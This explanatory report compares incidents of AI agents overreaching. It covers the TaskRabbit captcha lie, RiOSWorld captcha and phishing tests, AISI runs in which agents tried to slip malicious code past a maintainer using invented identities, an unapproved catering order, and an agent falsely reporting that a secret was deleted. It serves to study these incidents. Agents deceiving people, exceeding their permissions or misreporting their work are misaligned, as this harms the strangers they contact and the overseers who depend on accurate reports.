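Human control is harder to define in ordinary incidents like Magentic-One's. When agents try to reset a password after a site has suspended the account, they are making a decision that belongs to whoever runs the account. If they email a textbook author, the user is still in charge of the task but might have refused to let them send the email.

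## Similar behavior in other agents

Agents built on other software and other companies' models have also taken unauthorized steps. This makes it less likely that Magentic-One's agents tried to write to strangers only because of a quirk in the system's control loop or in the OpenAI models it ran on. In several cases that look similar, however, a person had told the agent to act or had pushed it toward doing so.

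### Controlled tests

The best-known case is older than Magentic-One. In 2023 an agent running GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, asked him to solve a captcha, and lied when he asked whether it was a robot. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, an account by the evaluation group now called METR, shows that people had arranged much of this. The prompt gave the model the task of hiring a human to open an account for it at 2Captcha, a paid captcha-solving service. It also supplied a TaskRabbit login, an email account, a debit card with a $250 balance and the fake name Mary Brown. The model had no browser, so a researcher clicked and typed for it and described the pages in text.

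The model offered $20, and the worker opened the account. When the model tried to log in to 2Captcha, it encountered another captcha and planned to delegate the problem to a copy of itself. The model asked the worker to solve the captcha only after a researcher replaced that step with a hint that he knew how to solve them. He solved it, then jokingly asked whether he was dealing with a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse, and it told him it had a vision impairment. It then sent him a second captcha, which expired before the model could use his answer, and the researcher ended the test.

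ARC Evals told the model to hire someone and nudged it toward the captcha request, but the model produced the lie itself, though the prompt had already given it a false name. Magentic-One's agents, by contrast, apparently came up with the idea of contacting people themselves, but Fourney and colleagues don't report that the agents lied to anyone.

*RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, includes two obstacles that Magentic-One's agents also met, login pages and captchas. It gave agents running ten models 492 risky tasks on a virtual machine, a software copy of a computer that testers can reset. The agents worked from screenshots and had at most 15 steps per task. They met a forged copy of a real website's login page in 33 tasks and a captcha in another 33. Fixed rules checked whether an agent completed the risky act, while GPT-4o read its reasoning and actions to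 judge whether it intended to. A run counted as unsafe if any step in it was unsafe.

On average, the agents intended to use the forged login page in 84.9% of runs and completed the risky act in 20.5%. For captchas, the figures were 74.6% and 37.5%. GPT-4o, which also ran most of Magentic-One's agents in the reported experiments, intended to pass the captcha in 56.7% of runs and succeeded in 22.6%. This is surprising because Magentic-One's agents refused to solve captchas. The difference could come from the prompts, the filters or the version of the model. Yang and colleagues nudged the agents with a prompt telling them not to give up easily and to try their best, but none of these tasks depended on an instruction to do something harmful.

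The percentages are poor estimates of everyday behavior. Yang and colleagues filtered out tasks that seldom triggered a risk, and they told the judge to count any attempt to click or type on a login page. The login scores therefore mostly reflect whether agents recognize a fake page. This is close to the phishing risk that worried Fourney and colleagues, but it has little to do with agents that keep trying a real login after it fails. The captcha scores are more relevant to overreach. The agents usually tried to get past the captcha because it blocked the user's task, and they didn't ask first.

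The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found behavior that was much closer to Magentic-One's attempts to recruit people, and far more serious. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

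About one in five of Mythos 5's 43 runs of the exercise included an unauthorized action. That rate shouldn't be applied elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

Nobody had told the agents whether they could deceive people. AISI had deliberately given them internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond the intended task. This resembles the set-up mistake behind Magentic-One's failed logins, and AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models toward rule-breaking solutions. But agents also overreached in runs where they had the instructions they needed. A faulty set-up therefore can't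 fully explain these incidents, which makes it less likely that fixing such mistakes would be enough to prevent similar behavior in other systems.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behavior but says it didn't expect anything so extensive or severe. Both views are reasonable, since an agent given a hacking exercise will probably try to hack something, but it is less obvious that it will invent colleagues to win over a stranger. AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that its actions were real and when it thought they were part of a fictional exercise. It has asked METR for an independent review.

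According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considers the Mythos 5 sequence its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behavior toward a real person without specific instructions. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reports that Anthropic promised to investigate with AISI, while OpenAI said its agents had violated rules on internet access. OpenAI's claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's statement that it hadn't specifically told the agents to avoid using the open internet.

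In a separate 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and outside researchers later traced unauthorized activity on at least 12 more websites to agents seemingly built by the company (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

### Field reports

In March 2026 a Semafor reporter received a publicity email from Gaskell, one of seven agents organizing a tech networking event under the supervision of three people. Gaskell used Anthropic's models through OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging services, a memory and a computer's tools. It identified itself as an AI agent. When the reporter asked which other journalists it had contacted, it refused to say because the list was confidential. She then asked for its raw logs, and it sent her the journalists' names and some of their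 emails.

Gaskell also disclosed that another agent had lost its email access after placing a £1,426 catering order without approval. Ordering food for an event served the agents' goal, but doing so without approval fits the definition of overreach well. Emailing reporters may have been ordinary work, since publicity is part of organizing an event, but Semafor doesn't report the agents' instructions.

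The evidence for the catering order is weak because it rests on what one agent disclosed about another. Khubair Nazir, the 19-year-old student behind the project, told Semafor that the agents couldn't distinguish public from private conversations. The article doesn't quote him on the order or mention whether the caterer delivered anything.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' reports about their own work can be wrong. The study looked at six OpenClaw agents in February 2026, running on either Anthropic's Claude Opus or Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. The agents had their own email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted control of their virtual machines. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with them and mostly tried to make them fail, so the study falls somewhere between a controlled test and a field report.

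Most of the agents' contact with people followed instructions. The researchers first gave the agents the names of lab members and instructions to greet them. After the two weeks, one researcher impersonated an agent's owner and told it to spread a false warning about a named person as widely as possible. The agent emailed its entire contact list and others, and within minutes recipients were asking the researcher about the message. The agent did harm by obeying the wrong person rather than by acting on its own initiative.

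The same agent, Ash, named six researchers without their consent in an account of its first week of emailing, which it posted on Discord and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Shapira and colleagues call the posting autonomous, but they trace it to an episode in which the owner had asked for a public summary. So the owner may well have wanted a post, and the agent presumably decided to include the names.

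Two other episodes more closely resemble what Magentic-One did when it was stuck. In one, researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to messages it had already answered until they limited it to unread ones. It repeated itself mechanically, as Magentic-One did with the failed logins, but each extra reply could bother someone.

In the second episode, a researcher who wasn't Ash's owner pressed it to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested resetting its whole email set-up. The researcher approved, and did so again when Ash double-checked. The reset cut Ash off from its mail but didn't delete the message, which the owner could still see in the online mailbox. Ash nevertheless reported that the secret was gone. A rule that agents must ask a person before drastic steps wouldn't have prevented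 this, because Ash did ask, but it asked someone who had no right to approve the step.

The agents also showed restraint. Ash refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even after several attempts to present this as a harmless exercise. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to alter stored emails directly, although it had access to the files. When a captcha stopped one agent from downloading a research paper, a second agent suggested asking the owner for the file, trying another address on the same website, or solving the captcha in a browser. The other address worked. The agents rarely started work on their own and tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently. Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure and didn't try to estimate how often failures happen.

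Agents can now also seek human help through a website built for it. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 public job posts collected from 5 to 20 February 2026 on RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace launched that month where agents can post jobs for people. Of these, 99 (32.7%) came through channels meant for software rather than the ordinary web page. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. Another, named "Cursor Agent", posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a programmer's code editor. A third posted a job to take a cold soft drink to a man outside a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30.

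Fast, repetitive posting suggests automation, but it doesn't show that an agent decided to hire anyone. A person could have written a script or told an agent what to post, and Mehta and Deshkumar can't rule out human operators. But an agent using a normal browser would look like a human visitor in their data. The share of jobs that agents posted on their own initiative could therefore be higher or lower than 32.7%. The study also describes six kinds of abuse, such as mass creation of accounts and impersonation in job interviews, but it gives inconsistent totals, with 35 posts when sorted by kind and 51 in the test of screening rules.

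### Accounts, people and who noticed

These cases were found in different ways, so they cannot show whether overreach has become more common. AISI ran one exercise 122 times, Shapira and colleagues invited people to break their agents, and the catering order was discovered because a reporter asked an agent for its logs. The cases are more useful for comparing the conditions in which agents overreached.

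| Case | What people prompted | Working accounts | Contact with real people | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, 2024 | Apparently not the search for outside help | No suitable ones in at least some cases | Attempts failed | Developers |
| ARC Evals | Hiring and the captcha request, but not the lie | TaskRabbit, email and a debit card | One worker | The researcher running the browser |
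| Yang and colleagues | Persistence in general | Not needed for the forged login pages | Not part of the login and captcha tests | Automated checks |
| AISI | The exercise, but not the deception | Accounts the agents created | A maintainer and others | Security staff and the maintainer |
| Semafor | The event, but not the catering order | Email | Reporters and, apparently, a caterer | Probably the supervisors |
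| Shapira and colleagues | Most of the contact | Email and Discord | Lab members and other contacts | Owners and recipients |
| Mehta and Deshkumar | Unknown | Marketplace accounts | Workers who saw the posts | Researchers reading public posts |

Magentic-One's attempts to reach people failed at least partly because the agents lacked tools or accounts. The OpenClaw agents had working email, and their messages arrived. The catering order is therefore a close match for what Fourney and colleagues feared, although the evidence for the order is weak. AISI's agents created accounts for themselves, so withholding an email account may not stop an agent that can sign up for services. Whether an agent can sign up depends on the agent and the service. Shapira and colleagues had to give their agents a lot of help to set up email accounts.

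The AISI case is also the closest match in how the agents came to contact people. In both cases, agents with a difficult task approached strangers without being told to. The content of the messages was very different, since Magentic-One addressed a polite question to a textbook author, whereas the AISI case involved an attempt to slip malicious code past someone. The TaskRabbit test also involved a captcha and a stranger, but the resemblance is more superficial because hiring a person was the assignment. The resemblance to the marketplace is more superficial too, because contacting people is the normal use of the site and outsiders don't know who wanted the jobs done.

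Microsoft's developers were watching Magentic-One's logs, and human observers may have stopped some of its attempts. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow its exercise live. The unauthorized actions began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 28 July. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour. Until then, the main protection had come from the agents' targets themselves. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public grew suspicious and opened it only in an isolated environment.

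People can protect themselves this way only if they have reason to be suspicious. The TaskRabbit worker asked directly and got a false answer. Mehta and Deshkumar found that RentAHuman.ai's data labeled 300 of the 303 job posts as coming from humans, including every post made through a channel meant for software.
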